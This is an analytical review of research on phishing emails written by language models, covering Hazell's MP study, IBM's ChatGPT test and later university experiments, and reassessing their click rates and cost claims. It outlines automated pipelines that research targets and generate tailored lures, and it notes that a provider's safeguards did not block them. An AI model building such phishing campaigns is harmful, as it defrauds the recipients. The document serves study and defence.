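# Phishing emails written by language models: Hazell's 2023 study, the IBM X-Force test and later experiments

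## What did Hazell's 2023 study of British MPs show?

Phishing is sending a deceptive message to get the recipient to click a link, open a file or give up information such as a password. It is the most frequently reported cybercrime in the United States, according to FBI data in Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*. In generic phishing, the attacker sends many people the same message and needs only a few to respond. In spear phishing, the attacker uses information about one recipient to tailor the message to them. Tailored messages tend to succeed more often, but someone has to research the recipient and write each one. Researchers commonly measure success by the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link.

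A large language model (LLM), such as OpenAI's GPT-4, is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write text in reply to instructions. When such models became widely available in late 2022, an obvious worry was that attackers would use them to do their research and writing. This help is usually called uplift. The messages may persuade more people, they may take less money or time to produce, or the attacker may need less skill. An email that persuades no better than one written by a human can still give a lot of uplift if it costs a hundredth as much.

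Automated spear phishing is older than LLMs. In 2016 John Seymour and Philip Tully of the security company ZeroFOX presented SNAP_R, a program that picked out promising targets on Twitter and wrote each one a tweet containing a link, on a topic taken from the user's own posts. *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media* (Seymour and Tully, 2018) describes a two-hour contest between SNAP_R and a person, using harmless links. SNAP_R reached 819 users and the person 129, so the program was about six times faster. Its click rate was at most 34%, against 38% for the person. The person was sending ready-made messages, though, so the contest is weak evidence of how SNAP_R would compare with someone who tailors each one. The speed ratio is also uncertain, because the slides *Weaponizing Data Science for Social Engineering* (Seymour and Tully, 2016) give the person about 200 targets,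 which would make SNAP_R only about four times faster but give it the higher click rate.

### From Wikipedia page to email

SNAP_R took expertise to build, and it wrote for a medium whose users forgive broken English. By 2023, anyone who could use OpenAI's models could have them write a fluent email. In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Effectively Scale Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2023), Julian Hazell, then a master's student at Oxford and a research assistant at the Centre for the Governance of AI, tested how much of a spear phishing campaign these models could handle. His notional targets were the more than 600 British Members of Parliament (MPs) elected in 2019.

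Hazell used a simple script written by GPT-4 to collect the MPs' public Wikipedia pages. GPT-3.5, an earlier and cheaper OpenAI model, turned each page into a brief biography. A model then wrote one email per MP, including details such as region, party and personal interests. OpenAI's safeguards did not prevent any of these steps.

MPs are convenient subjects because their careers are on public record and already summarized in biographies, whereas an accounts clerk at a mid-sized firm has no Wikipedia page. Hazell showed that a model can turn an existing biography into a tailored message, but not that it can find information about just anyone.

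Hazell compared the emails that different models wrote to an MP. The email from GPT-3, the oldest model, was generic enough to send to any MP. GPT-3.5 mentioned the constituency, but Hazell found its email rather vague. GPT-4 used the MP's earlier career and trade-union family background, and tailored the request to a Labour MP's politics. Hazell acknowledged that parts of the emails might seem exaggerated or contrived, but the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 impressed him, and he took this as a sign of how fast the technology was advancing.

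Hazell also tried an open model, one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, run and modify. It was a fine-tuned version of Meta's 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. On what he called a superficial examination, its email was about as good as GPT-3.5's, but its output varied much more. Some emails were fairly convincing, some were poor and some had nothing to do with the task.

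All these models are now several generations old, so the ranking is out of date. Hazell also offers the further sample emails in his appendix, one per model, as evidence that newer models write more sophisticated messages. That comparison is weak because each model had a different target and a different instruction. His instruction to GPT-3 named no individual, while the one to GPT-4 supplied names, dates and an event, so the GPT-4 email was bound to look more specific. A reader can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the instruction.

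### Cost, time and skill

The same appendix gives a price and approximate time for each sample. Claude, in the last two rows, is Anthropic's model family.

| Model | Cost of one email | Time to write it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | under $0.01 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | under $0.01 | 14 seconds |
| GPT-4 | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| Claude Instant | under $0.01 | 3 seconds |
| Claude-v1 | $0.01 | 7 seconds |

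Elsewhere in the paper, Hazell puts the cost per email at less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with more advanced models such as GPT-4. His headline claim that each MP email cost a fraction of a cent therefore fits GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4, although he says he used both. In a June 2023 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he mentions only GPT-3.5 for the 600 MPs and gives an average of 14 seconds per email.

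People tend to remember the study's claim that a hacker using Claude could produce 1,000 spear phishing emails for $10 in under two hours. Multiplying the cost and time of the single Claude-v1 email in the table by 1,000 gives $10 and one hour 57 minutes, so the claim looks like a reasonable projection from one email, with no sign of a timed run. The same arithmetic for 600 emails from GPT-4, written one after another, gives about $12 and nearly seven hours.

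Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity, and he reports that he completed key steps of a mass campaign in as little as a few hours. Those steps were designing the instructions, gathering background on the targets and generating hundreds of emails.

The study makes a strong case that language models cut the cost of writing phishing emails, even without a human comparison, since no person researches and writes a tailored email in 14 seconds for less than a cent. But writing is only one of an attacker's expenses. Hazell argues that as a campaign grows, the average cost of each email soon approaches the cost of running the model. That leaves out what the attacker spends on delivering the messages, on the fake page or infected file they lead to, and on exploiting any stolen passwords. Some of this was already cheap. Seymour and Tully pointed out in 2018 that a free program, the Social-Engineer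 Toolkit, would build the malicious pages and files, but its users still had to write the message themselves. Hazell's emails would fill that gap. He adds that if tailoring costs next to nothing, it may also pay to target people whom attackers now ignore, an argument about the economics of targeted attacks that others had begun long before.

The evidence on skill is more limited because it comes only from Hazell's own experience, and he was an Oxford researcher who studied the misuse of AI and was familiar with the models. Someone with no security training can still be far better placed than the low-skilled criminal in his argument. Hazell also had GPT-4 write a basic piece of malicious code, but he did not think this showed that LLMs could design sophisticated malware. He judged most of the code that criminals were then getting from ChatGPT to be rudimentary and almost certainly weaker than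 what they could already find online.

### What Hazell did not measure

Hazell never sent the emails, so the study has no click rate and doesn't show whether MPs or their assistants would have been fooled or suspicious. He also didn't compare the emails with human-written ones, either from professional testers or from real campaigns. He calls them realistic, but that is his own judgement. He could have asked a panel of readers to rate the emails without knowing who or what had written them, which would have been easy and harmed nobody. Sending deceptive emails to several hundred legislators would have been much harder to justify, and a student can't fairly be faulted for not doing it.

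Hazell's emails had no recipients, so his study did not measure persuasion, the first kind of uplift. The test of SNAP_R, which wrote far cruder text, counted real clicks. Hazell cites earlier research in which tailoring made people more likely to open a message and act on it, and his emails were plainly tailored. It is plausible that they would have worked, but a recipient may react quite differently to a message full of biographical detail in slightly contrived prose than to one from a skilled human impostor.

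Hazell also changed the paper's title in a way that bears on this point. The paper first appeared in May 2023 as "Large Language Models Can Be Used To Effectively Scale Spear Phishing Campaigns", and he later renamed it "Spear Phishing With Large Language Models". The word "effectively" suggests that someone tested the effect, while the new title only names the subject. The text of the first version was already inconsistent on this. In the abstract, Hazell says that his findings "reveal" the messages to be realistic and cost-effective, but in the conclusion he says only that handing the writing to LLMs "could improve" the effectiveness of cybercriminals, which is as much as his experiment supports.

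Later researchers have tended to use the study in that way. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites the MP emails as an example of LLM-written spear phishing, then cites a different experiment, with real recipients, on whether such messages work.

### Two proposals and a caveat

Hazell did not expect changes to the models themselves to solve the problem. A request for a phishing email looks much like a request for a marketing email, and he saw no practical way to filter training data so that a model could write marketing emails but not phishing emails. He thought blunt restrictions would hinder legitimate use as well as misuse.

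Hazell's first proposal was structured access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and people can use it only through a controlled interface. The developer can then monitor use, ban people who break the rules and help the police trace text used in a crime back to an account. He suggested screening requests in layers, with a small model sorting them by risk and a more capable one examining those that look dangerous.

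The second was to use LLMs for defence. A model could check incoming mail for web addresses that imitate well-known ones, or compare a message with earlier correspondence from the same contact and flag a change in style. Unlike a busy person, it could give every email the same scrutiny. Hazell pointed to Sec-PaLM, a security model Google had announced that spring, as an early sign of adoption. He did not test such a defence on his own 600 emails.

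By Hazell's own reasoning, the first proposal has a problem. If phishing and marketing requests look alike, a screening model will also have trouble telling them apart. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this point further in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay on AI Snake Oil. They argue that a phishing email is malicious because of the linked page or attached file, and that the model writing the email has access to neither, so it could be made to refuse phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails. They conclude that defences belong downstream, chiefly in email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses.

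Narayanan and Kapoor's view is compatible with part of Hazell's scheme. They say that the developer of a closed model, which people can use only through the developer's service, can identify malicious use by reviewing its records, and that this is far easier than building safety into the model. An analyst can study hundreds of requests from one account together instead of judging each alone. Six hundred emails to different legislators, each urging the reader to open an attachment, would make a conspicuous pattern. But in 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor saw no reliable evidence on whether developers caught such patterns in practice, because the companies disclosed so little.

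This monitoring doesn't cover models that run on an attacker's own computer. Hazell warned that capable open models could undermine structured access, since their users can't be monitored and can retrain them for harmful purposes. He thought structured access was worth keeping as long as the best closed models stayed clearly ahead. But he advised policymakers not to rush into regulating open models, because in 2023 he saw little evidence that they could do significant harm by helping cybercrime at scale.

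### The question of marginal risk

That caveat about open models led to the closest outside reading of the paper, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. (Foundation models are the wider class of AI systems that includes LLMs.) Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of AI misuse, each on a different danger, with Hazell's covering spear phishing. They used a six-step framework, adapted from threat analysis in computer security, to assess whether each study gave evidence of marginal risk. This is the harm a technology adds beyond what existing tools already allow, after accounting for what existing defences already stop.

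Hazell did well on the first step, clearly identifying the threat as personalised scam emails from low-skilled attackers who leave the writing to an LLM. Kapoor and colleagues gave him partial credit for describing the existing risk. He had recounted the 2014 attack on Sony, which he said caused $70 million to $100 million in damage, and the 2016 breach of an email account belonging to the chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, but he had not estimated how much harm spear phishing does overall. The two cases also pose a problem for the argument that LLMs give attackers uplift, because hackers working for North Korea and Russia carried out the attacks years before anyone had an LLM to help. State-backed attackers could already afford to tailor messages by hand, so cheap tailoring ought to matter most to attackers with less money, and neither case involved attackers of that kind.

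Kapoor and colleagues found almost no discussion of existing defences in Hazell's study. Email services scan messages for signs of fraud, and operating systems warn users about dangerous files. A filter that blocks a known malicious link will block it however well the email is written. Hazell did not test his emails against any filter, but a 2026 study later tested a spam filter on LLM-written emails. Kapoor and colleagues also found no analysis of marginal risk and no examination of the argument's assumptions, such as the assumption that existing defences will fail. They gave Hazell's two proposals partial credit on the remaining step, the ease of defending against new risks.

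Hazell's one piece of evidence from the field came from the security company Darktrace, which had reported a 135% increase in "novel social engineering attacks" among its customers between January and February 2023. He repeated the company's explanation that chatbots such as ChatGPT were responsible. This evidence is weak because it covers only two months and comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks. The rise coincided with the spread of ChatGPT but may have had other causes.

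In Hazell's defence, Kapoor and colleagues were assessing the case against open models, which were a small part of his paper. He gave them a short passage with one sample email and a few paragraphs on policy, in which he said that the evidence of harm was slight. At the step on marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues marked him down for not analysing how open models could get past the protections in email services and operating systems, a question he had not set out to answer. They found six of the seven studies incomplete, but they say plainly that a missing element does not make a study flawed. They deny only that these studies, taken alone, demonstrate an increase in risk from open models.

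The reply is sound on the comparison between open and closed models but weaker on the rest of the assessment. A spam filter receives the same email whether GPT-4 or a LLaMA model wrote it, so Hazell's failure to discuss filters weakens the argument in either case. The assessment also doesn't show that the added risk is small. In a post that accompanied the paper, Kapoor and colleagues warned that low marginal risk today doesn't prove the risk will stay low, since both models and defences change. Measuring how much an LLM adds to the danger of phishing would require sending its emails and a human's to comparable groups of real people, through their usual spam filters, and counting the clicks.

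## What did IBM X-Force find when it tested ChatGPT against human phishers?

IBM published a test of this kind on 24 October 2023, five months after Hazell's paper. Its leader was Stephanie Carruthers, chief people hacker at X-Force Red, an IBM team that stages mock attacks on clients to find their weaknesses. The test was a phishing simulation, a harmless phishing email sent to an organisation's own staff to train them or measure their responses. Carruthers wanted to know whether emails written by ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, could get as many clicks as her team's.

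The recipients were about 1,600 employees of a global healthcare company, which TechRepublic says is in Canada. Half got an email written by ChatGPT and half got one written by X-Force Red. Two other organisations had agreed to take part but withdrew. In her account for IBM, Carruthers writes that they had reviewed both emails and expected too many staff to fall for them. Axios' *ChatGPT-written phishing emails are already scary good* (2023) attributes the withdrawals to the ChatGPT email alone, but Carruthers was there, so her version is safer to rely on.

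The team used five prompts to get ChatGPT to write an email about career advancement that appeared to come from a human resources manager at the company. The prompts dealt with the concerns of healthcare staff in general. IBM doesn't say which version of ChatGPT it used, but any version from 2023 is now several generations old.

The human writers first researched the company on its blog, LinkedIn and the employer-review site Glassdoor. They learned that it had recently launched a staff wellness programme, that employees liked the programme, and who ran it. They then wrote a short email asking staff to fill in a survey by the end of the week. Carruthers considers surveys a risky pretext because many people ignore or distrust them, but the team thought its findings justified the risk.

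Everyone in a group got essentially the same text, so neither email was spear phishing. IBM sent its emails to real recipients, but unlike Hazell's, they weren't tailored to individuals.

### The results

The human email had a click rate of 14% and the ChatGPT email 11%. Employees also reported the ChatGPT email as suspicious more often. IBM's text gives no percentages for this, but SecurityWeek's *The $64k Question* and ABA Banking Journal's *Study* (2023) both give reporting rates of 59% for the ChatGPT email and 52% for the human email, while VentureBeat gives 59% and 51%.

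IBM's account includes no test of whether chance could explain these gaps, so the last two columns of the table were calculated for this report. They use the standard comparison of two proportions and assume 800 people per group. The 95% interval is the range of true gaps that fits the data reasonably well. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two emails performed the same.

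| Measure | Human | ChatGPT | Gap in points | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 14% | 11% | 3 | −0.2 to 6.2 | 0.07 |
| Reported (SecurityWeek) | 52% | 59% | 7 | 2.1 to 11.9 | 0.005 |
| Reported (VentureBeat) | 51% | 59% | 8 | 3.1 to 12.9 | 0.001 |

About 112 people clicked on the human-written email and 88 on ChatGPT's, a gap of about 24. The confidence interval for the gap includes both zero and a human lead of six percentage points, so the test doesn't show whether the two emails were equally good at getting clicks. Because the published rates are rounded to whole percentages, the exact p-value could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.2. Carruthers wrote that humans had won "by the narrowest of margins", which is slightly more than the click rates can support.

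A test would need about 1,900 people per email to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of three percentage points. IBM's test would have had enough people, at 2,400 per email, if the two organisations that withdrew had each contributed as many staff as the healthcare company.

The reporting gap is much harder to attribute to chance, whichever press figure is right. It is more than twice the click gap, although The Decoder's *AI-generated phishing emails are closing in on human effectiveness, IBM study reveals* calls it small. The gap also matters in practice because a security team that gets a report can block the link for everyone else. Reports far outnumbered clicks for both emails. The company ran phishing simulations every month, so its staff had plenty of practice at spotting phishing emails.

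All these calculations assume that employees acted independently. If colleagues warned one another, the true uncertainty would be larger. IBM calls the experiment an A/B test, which normally means assigning people to groups at random, but it doesn't describe how it divided the staff. It also doesn't say whether the emails had to get through the company's spam filter. Nor does it give a data-entry rate, the share of recipients who type information such as a password into the linked page.

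According to TechRepublic, the company's average click rate was 8%, probably because its monthly simulations used ready-made templates, while X-Force Red's phishing emails averaged 18%. ChatGPT's email therefore did three points better than the company's usual templates and three points worse than the human-written email. The comparison with the templates is rough because they went out at other times and covered other topics, but it suggests that a chatbot could already improve on stock phishing emails in 2023.

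### Why the test can't isolate authorship

Even with 100,000 recipients, the test would have compared only two emails, one from each author. The large groups help to show how those two did against each other, but phishing emails by the same author can vary a lot. The human email fell four points short of X-Force Red's average, a wider gap than the one between it and ChatGPT's, although differences between client companies may account for some of the shortfall.

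The two emails also differed in much more than who wrote them. ChatGPT's email was about career advancement and had a long subject line. The human email was about a wellness programme that the staff already knew and liked. It drew on research into the company, addressed recipients by name and had a short subject line. Any of these differences could have produced the three-point gap. Adding names takes no writing skill, since ordinary mailing software can do it.

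Carruthers gives three reasons why the humans won: emotional intelligence, personalisation and the subject line. Her example of emotional intelligence is that the humans chose a real wellness programme at the company as their topic, while ChatGPT chose a broad one. But this reflects a difference in information, because nobody had told ChatGPT about the programme. A human writer who knew only that the recipients worked in healthcare might well have picked a broad topic too.

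She had some reason to think that ChatGPT also wrote less well. She told Axios that its email felt "cold and robotic", and SecurityWeek that her attempts to add warmth made the writing either colder or "really wacky". She had nearly a decade of experience in the field, but the test did not measure writing quality separately from research. IBM could have done so by giving ChatGPT the notes on the wellness programme and asking a human to write an email about career advancement without any research. A later university study did match topics across authors.

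IBM also advised companies to teach staff that a long email can be a sign of AI writing. The test's only evidence for this is one email with a long subject line, and a user can ask a model for something shorter.

### Five minutes against 16 hours

The test's best-known finding is that ChatGPT produced its email in five minutes, whereas Carruthers's team generally takes about 16 hours. She concluded from this that attackers could save nearly two days of work. The two times don't cover the same work, so they don't show that ChatGPT is 192 times faster.

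The 16 hours are the team's usual time, and IBM doesn't say how long the wellness email took. Kosinski and Carruthers say in *With generative AI, social engineering gets more dangerous—and harder to spot* that research on the target company accounts for much of the total. ChatGPT did no research on the company, so part of the time saved comes from skipping the step that Carruthers credits for the human win. A person who also skipped it could surely write a general email about career advancement in much less than 16 hours, though IBM didn't time anyone doing that.

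The five-minute figure excludes the time spent developing the prompts. Carruthers told SecurityWeek that she "spent hours" on them and that the first ones were "garbage". For a single email, the time saved was therefore less than the headline suggests, though nobody has published how much less.

However, an attacker could reuse the prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that they took five hours to develop. The first email would then take five hours and five minutes, but the average would fall to 35 minutes over ten emails and eight minutes over a hundred. IBM's comparison works best as an estimate for an attacker who already has good prompts and is content with an email that involves no research. That attacker still saves a lot of time, which fits Hazell's evidence that writing had become very cheap.

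An expert developed these prompts. According to Axios, Carruthers thought at the time that ChatGPT would speed up experienced attackers more than it would equip beginners, because users needed background knowledge to write prompts that worked. Her view conflicts with Hazell's argument about low-skilled attackers.

IBM has repeated the figure many times with fewer of its qualifications. IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2024* (2024) still applied it to writing an email, citing "a potential time savings of nearly 2 days". In the press release for that index, IBM (2024) wrote that AI "can speed up attacks by nearly two days". That is a bigger claim, because an attack involves much more than an email, and Carruthers had explicitly excluded infrastructure setup from her 16 hours. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) said the company had found that generative AI cut the time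 for a convincing phishing email from 16 hours to five minutes, although the original test never timed humans and AI on the same task.

### Attackers' use of AI and Carruthers's later view

By October 2023, X-Force had seen criminals advertising chatbots without safeguards for use in phishing, but it had not seen wide use of generative AI in real campaigns. Carruthers told TechRepublic that attackers were already very good at phishing, so they had little reason to spend time and money on improving it.

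IBM's data for the rest of that year fit her explanation. Its 2024 index reported no concrete evidence so far of cyberattacks engineered with generative AI, and a 44% fall in phishing volume from 2022 to 2023. IBM thought the likely causes were better defences and a shift to stolen passwords. The fall came in ChatGPT's first full year, which weakens the case that the rise Darktrace reported early that year was the start of a wave of AI phishing. However, the two companies were counting different things, each among its own customers.

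IBM's assessment has since changed. Its 2025 breach report, based on interviews at 600 breached organisations, found that attackers had used AI in 16% of the breaches. In 37% of those cases they used it for phishing, which works out at about 6% of all breaches. IBM presented the 16% as a result of the time saving from its 2023 test, but a single year's figure can't show that. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports a 56% increase in AI-driven attacks over the year before. These numbers depend on victims knowing that an attacker used AI, which they can rarely tell from an email. IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) is more measured about methods, saying that attackers now use generative AI to expand their social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information), but that it "has not changed playbooks".

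When ChatGPT came out in 2022, Carruthers thought con artist was the one job generative AI couldn't take, because it would first have to understand a person and build a campaign around them. Before the 2023 test, she would have bet on the humans, "hands down". Working on the prompts made her nervous, and afterwards she told Axios the result made her "kind of fearful for the future" and wondered what the technology would be like in six months.

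Her article with Matthew Kosinski, an IBM staff editor, came out on 19 May 2025, according to the citation in Canary Trap's *AI-Powered Social Engineering Threats*. "We've reached the point where I am concerned," she says, because a model can now write a phishing message tailored to her after very few prompts. The article attributes the change to models that can search the web and to AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks and act on what they find. If her explanation of the 2023 result was right, this change should worry her most, since research on the target was the humans' main advantage.

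At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024, she and a partner competed against an AI system to see who could get more out of strangers in live scam calls. Kosinski reports in *Scam (increasingly) likely* that she again expected to win easily, but the humans won only narrowly. She now expects AI to overtake people eventually. One contest by phone isn't much evidence about email, and the 2025 article with Kosinski repeats the earlier figures of five minutes and 16 hours but reports no new click rates.

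## What did later experiments on real recipients find?

IBM's two emails, with click rates of 14% and 11%, differed in topic and research as well as author. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, removed most of those differences. They worked with the security team of a large public university, which already ran monthly phishing simulations, and emailed 9,129 employees, from professors to student workers. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from the same instructions. The researchers then lightly edited the professional's emails so that each pair matched in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency, but did not change the style.

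All six emails were lateral phishing, meaning they appeared to come from inside the recipient's organisation. One pair, supposedly from the recipient's supervisor, concerned professional development. Another pair came from a university address and offered glasses for a coming solar eclipse. The third pair offered a job and was supposedly from an employee the recipient didn't know. About 1,500 people got each email. Bethany and colleagues recorded click rates and data-entry rates.

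| Topic | Clicked: human | Clicked: GPT-4 | Entered data: human | Entered data: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| All three | 10.9% | 12.2% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

GPT-4's overall click rate was 1.2 percentage points higher than the professional's. Bethany and colleagues mark this difference as statistically significant, but their test statistic of 1.84 corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.1 to 2.5 points. This is good evidence that GPT-4's emails did at least as well as the professional's, but only weak evidence that they did better.

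GPT-4's lead over the professional comes entirely from the eclipse email. On the other two topics combined, 13.0% of recipients clicked the link in GPT-4's emails and 13.1% in the professional's. Among people who opened the eclipse emails, 26% clicked in GPT-4's and 18% in the professional's, so the subject line can't fully explain the difference. But this was one pair of emails, and a second attempt by either author might have had a different result.

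The topic of the email affected the click rate far more than who wrote it. About 21% of recipients clicked the link in the supervisor's email and 5% clicked the one in the job offer, regardless of the author. The sender changed along with the topic, so some of that difference may be due to trust in a supervisor. Of the 463 people who entered data, 34 answered a questionnaire, and they rated the internal address as a stronger reason for trusting the email than its urgency. Job offers were also the most common scam at the university, so staff had probably seen many of them. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025), an analysis of more than 68,000 simulation emails at 36 organisations, also reports large differences between scenarios.

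Matching the topics made the comparison fair but removed the choice of topic, which Carruthers thought had helped her team. The experiment therefore compared how well each author could word a message on a set topic.

### Tailored emails at a German university

Hazell tailored his emails to individuals but never sent them. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues both tailored and sent emails for *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference. The recipients were 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig. A program searched the web for each person's email address and found public information about 4,010 of them. Open models running on a single graphics card then wrote a profile of each person and a matching email in about 45 seconds, for about three cents. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, which was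 small even for the time.

For comparison, a senior researcher with phishing expertise wrote tailored emails to 100 people. The researcher had the same information and invented senders as the models, with five minutes to read and two to write. Other employees got either a generic survey invitation written by GPT-4o or a generic password-reset message adapted from a template the university had already used in awareness training.

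The published click rates were 10.0% for the LLM's tailored emails, 24.2% for the researcher's, 3.7% for GPT-4o's generic email and 4.1% for the human-written one. Czybik and colleagues conclude that LLM-based spear phishing "almost triples" the click rate of generic phishing, but the counts in their appendix support a smaller gain.

Their exact figure is 2.74, but it includes the researcher's much more successful emails as well as the LLM's. The LLM's published rate of 10.0% is also clicks divided by emails sent, while the other three rates are clicks divided by emails delivered. Measured the same way as the others, the LLM's rate is 10.4%, which is 2.6 times the generic rate.

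A bigger problem is that about 85% of the generic emails delivered went to people with no public information about them, who could not have received a tailored email. Only 3.6% of these people clicked, compared with 5.9% of the people who had public information and got the same generic emails. Czybik and colleagues had randomly set aside 600 people with public information as a control group, which is the fairest baseline.

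| Comparison | Tailored emails | Generic emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tailored emails, including the researcher's, against all generic ones | 354 of 3,276 (10.8%) | 144 of 3,653 (3.9%) | 2.7 |
| LLM's tailored emails against all generic ones | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 144 of 3,653 (3.9%) | 2.6 |
| The same, only among people with public information | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.8 |

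Tailoring raised the click rate about 1.8-fold, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 2.5. The gain varied with the generic email used for comparison. It was 2.1-fold against the password-reset message, which staff may have recognised from their training. It was only 1.5-fold against GPT-4o's survey invitation, and chance could explain that gain (p = 0.06). An almost twofold gain at three cents an email is substantial, but well short of a tripling.

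People with the most public information about them clicked least on the LLM's tailored emails. Their click rate was 6.3%, against 12.7% for people with little public information and 12.1% for those with a moderate amount. Generic emails had a click rate of about 5.5% in the group with the most public information, so tailoring made almost no difference there. Hazell's MPs, each with a Wikipedia page, would probably have belonged to this group.

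Czybik and colleagues suggest that the model paraphrased long profiles more freely and lost the concrete details. Their evidence is slight, since the typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one. The topics may also have been too familiar. The model mostly wrote about things like conferences and collaborations, and academics with a large web presence get many such invitations, both genuine and fraudulent.

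The researcher's lead over the LLM is much clearer. Of the 99 people who received one of the researcher's emails, 24 clicked, and the 95% interval of 17% to 34% is well above the LLM's rate. Unlike in IBM's test, the researcher and the LLM worked from the same kind of public information, and the researcher evidently made better use of it than a small model could. One person wrote all 100 emails, so it is unknown whether other people would do as well.

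A week before the first emails went out, the university told staff to expect a phishing exercise and to delete anything suspicious. This probably lowered all the click rates, but it is less of a problem for comparing them, because everyone got the same warning.

### Why another experiment found no human lead

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, found that people clicked on AI phishing emails about as often as on one written by human experts. They divided 101 volunteers at random into four groups. The click rate was 12% for ordinary spam, 54% for the human experts' email, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails that a person checked and sometimes improved. GPT-4o did the research and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails. The journal version,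 *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), reports the same rates.

These groups were tiny, and the rates correspond to 13 clicks from 24 people for the human experts and 14 from 26 for the automated system. The 95% interval for the gap extends about 28 points in either direction, so the experiment could easily have missed a human lead as large as the 14 points at Braunschweig. It would be more accurate to describe the result as "no detectable difference" than as parity.

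The human emails also differed between the experiments. At Braunschweig, the researcher wrote to each person individually. Heiding and colleagues had their experts write one email about a cross-disciplinary research project and send it to their whole group with each recipient's name added, while the AI tailored every message. The experts' email was good and would suit almost any student or researcher, but the experiment doesn't show how the AI would have done against experts who tailored theirs.

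A formatting error makes the human result even harder to interpret. It changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 human emails, and Heiding and colleagues report that 72% of those recipients clicked, which leaves five clicks from the other 13 people (38%). If the error attracted clicks, the AI emails were more effective than the human ones. It is also quite possible, with so few people, that the difference was chance, which would show how unstable the human emails' 54% click rate is.

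The choice of model probably matters too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the leading models of 2024, while Czybik and colleagues used small ones that an attacker could run privately. When they also tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it wrote better profiles than their local models. A stronger model might well have narrowed the gap at Braunschweig, but they didn't measure clicks on emails written by one.

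Recruitment helps explain why click rates were so much higher in the smaller experiment. The volunteers had answered flyers and university emails offering a $5 gift card or donation. They expected "targeted marketing emails", and they had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, which made it easier for the AI to find the right person. The Braunschweig staff had given no such information and were expecting phishing.

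The seven-minute limit at Braunschweig put the human researcher at a disadvantage, so it can't explain the human lead there. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes per person to gather as much information as their AI tool did and write the emails by hand. With that much time, the Braunschweig researcher might have had a larger lead.

Heiding and colleagues see their result as a sign of rapid progress, since AI had needed human help to match experts in the previous year's studies. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024) describes an earlier test by Heiding's group on 112 people. GPT-4's emails had a click rate of 37%, emails that followed an expert method without AI had 74%, and emails that combined the two had 62%. Between the two tests, the AI rate rose from 37% to 54%, but the human rate fell from 74% to 54%. Better models can't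 explain the fall in the human rate, which must have come from differences in the participants or the emails. Those differences could also have changed the AI rate.

### Larger samples, students and ratings

Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, tested LLM-written emails, emails with QR codes and conventional phishing at three companies. The LLM used public information about each company. Czybik and colleagues put the number of participants at 36,699 and report click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies. But the smallest company received only 60 emails across all three types, so a few people clicking could produce a rate that high. Czybik and colleagues also list a 2025 master's thesis by Nathan Sniegowski of Marquette University, with 23,743 participants, in which LLM-written emails often seemed more credible because they were polished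 and fitted their context.

Another master's thesis, *Artificial Scams* (Maroni, 2026), tested an automated system that started with only an email address. Its tailored emails got substantially more clicks than a generic one, and getting the recipient's name right was essential. But some of the gap may come from differences between the two groups of students, because those who got the tailored emails had signed up through cybersecurity and machine-learning courses, while those who got the generic one were engineering students from a list supplied by the university's IT department.

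Some researchers rate emails instead of sending them, which doesn't show whether anyone would click. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares emails that LLMs wrote using people's social media posts with 3,937 reported phishing emails that LLMs had classed as spear phishing. The LLM-written emails scored higher on all eight criteria, including persuasiveness. But the reported emails scored only 8.6% for personalisation, so they were easy to beat on that criterion, and probably few of them were spear phishing in the usual sense.

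### Filters

The main Braunschweig experiment doesn't show whether existing defences would have stopped the emails, because the university set its spam filter to let them through. In a separate check, Czybik and colleagues tested the university's commercial filter on their emails, and it flagged one of 3,949. The wording clearly did little to trigger the filter, but the links led to a harmless training page, so there was no malicious page or file to detect. They add that a filter could have caught the campaign by its repeated sender names once someone had noticed the pattern.

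Weinz and colleagues had more trouble with security filters. When they tested their system for the smallest company from a newly bought domain, Gmail put the messages in the junk folder and some other providers blocked them completely. Google's browser protection also blocked the linked page until the researchers reported it as harmless. Fluent text did not make up for the sender's lack of reputation, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for downstream defences.

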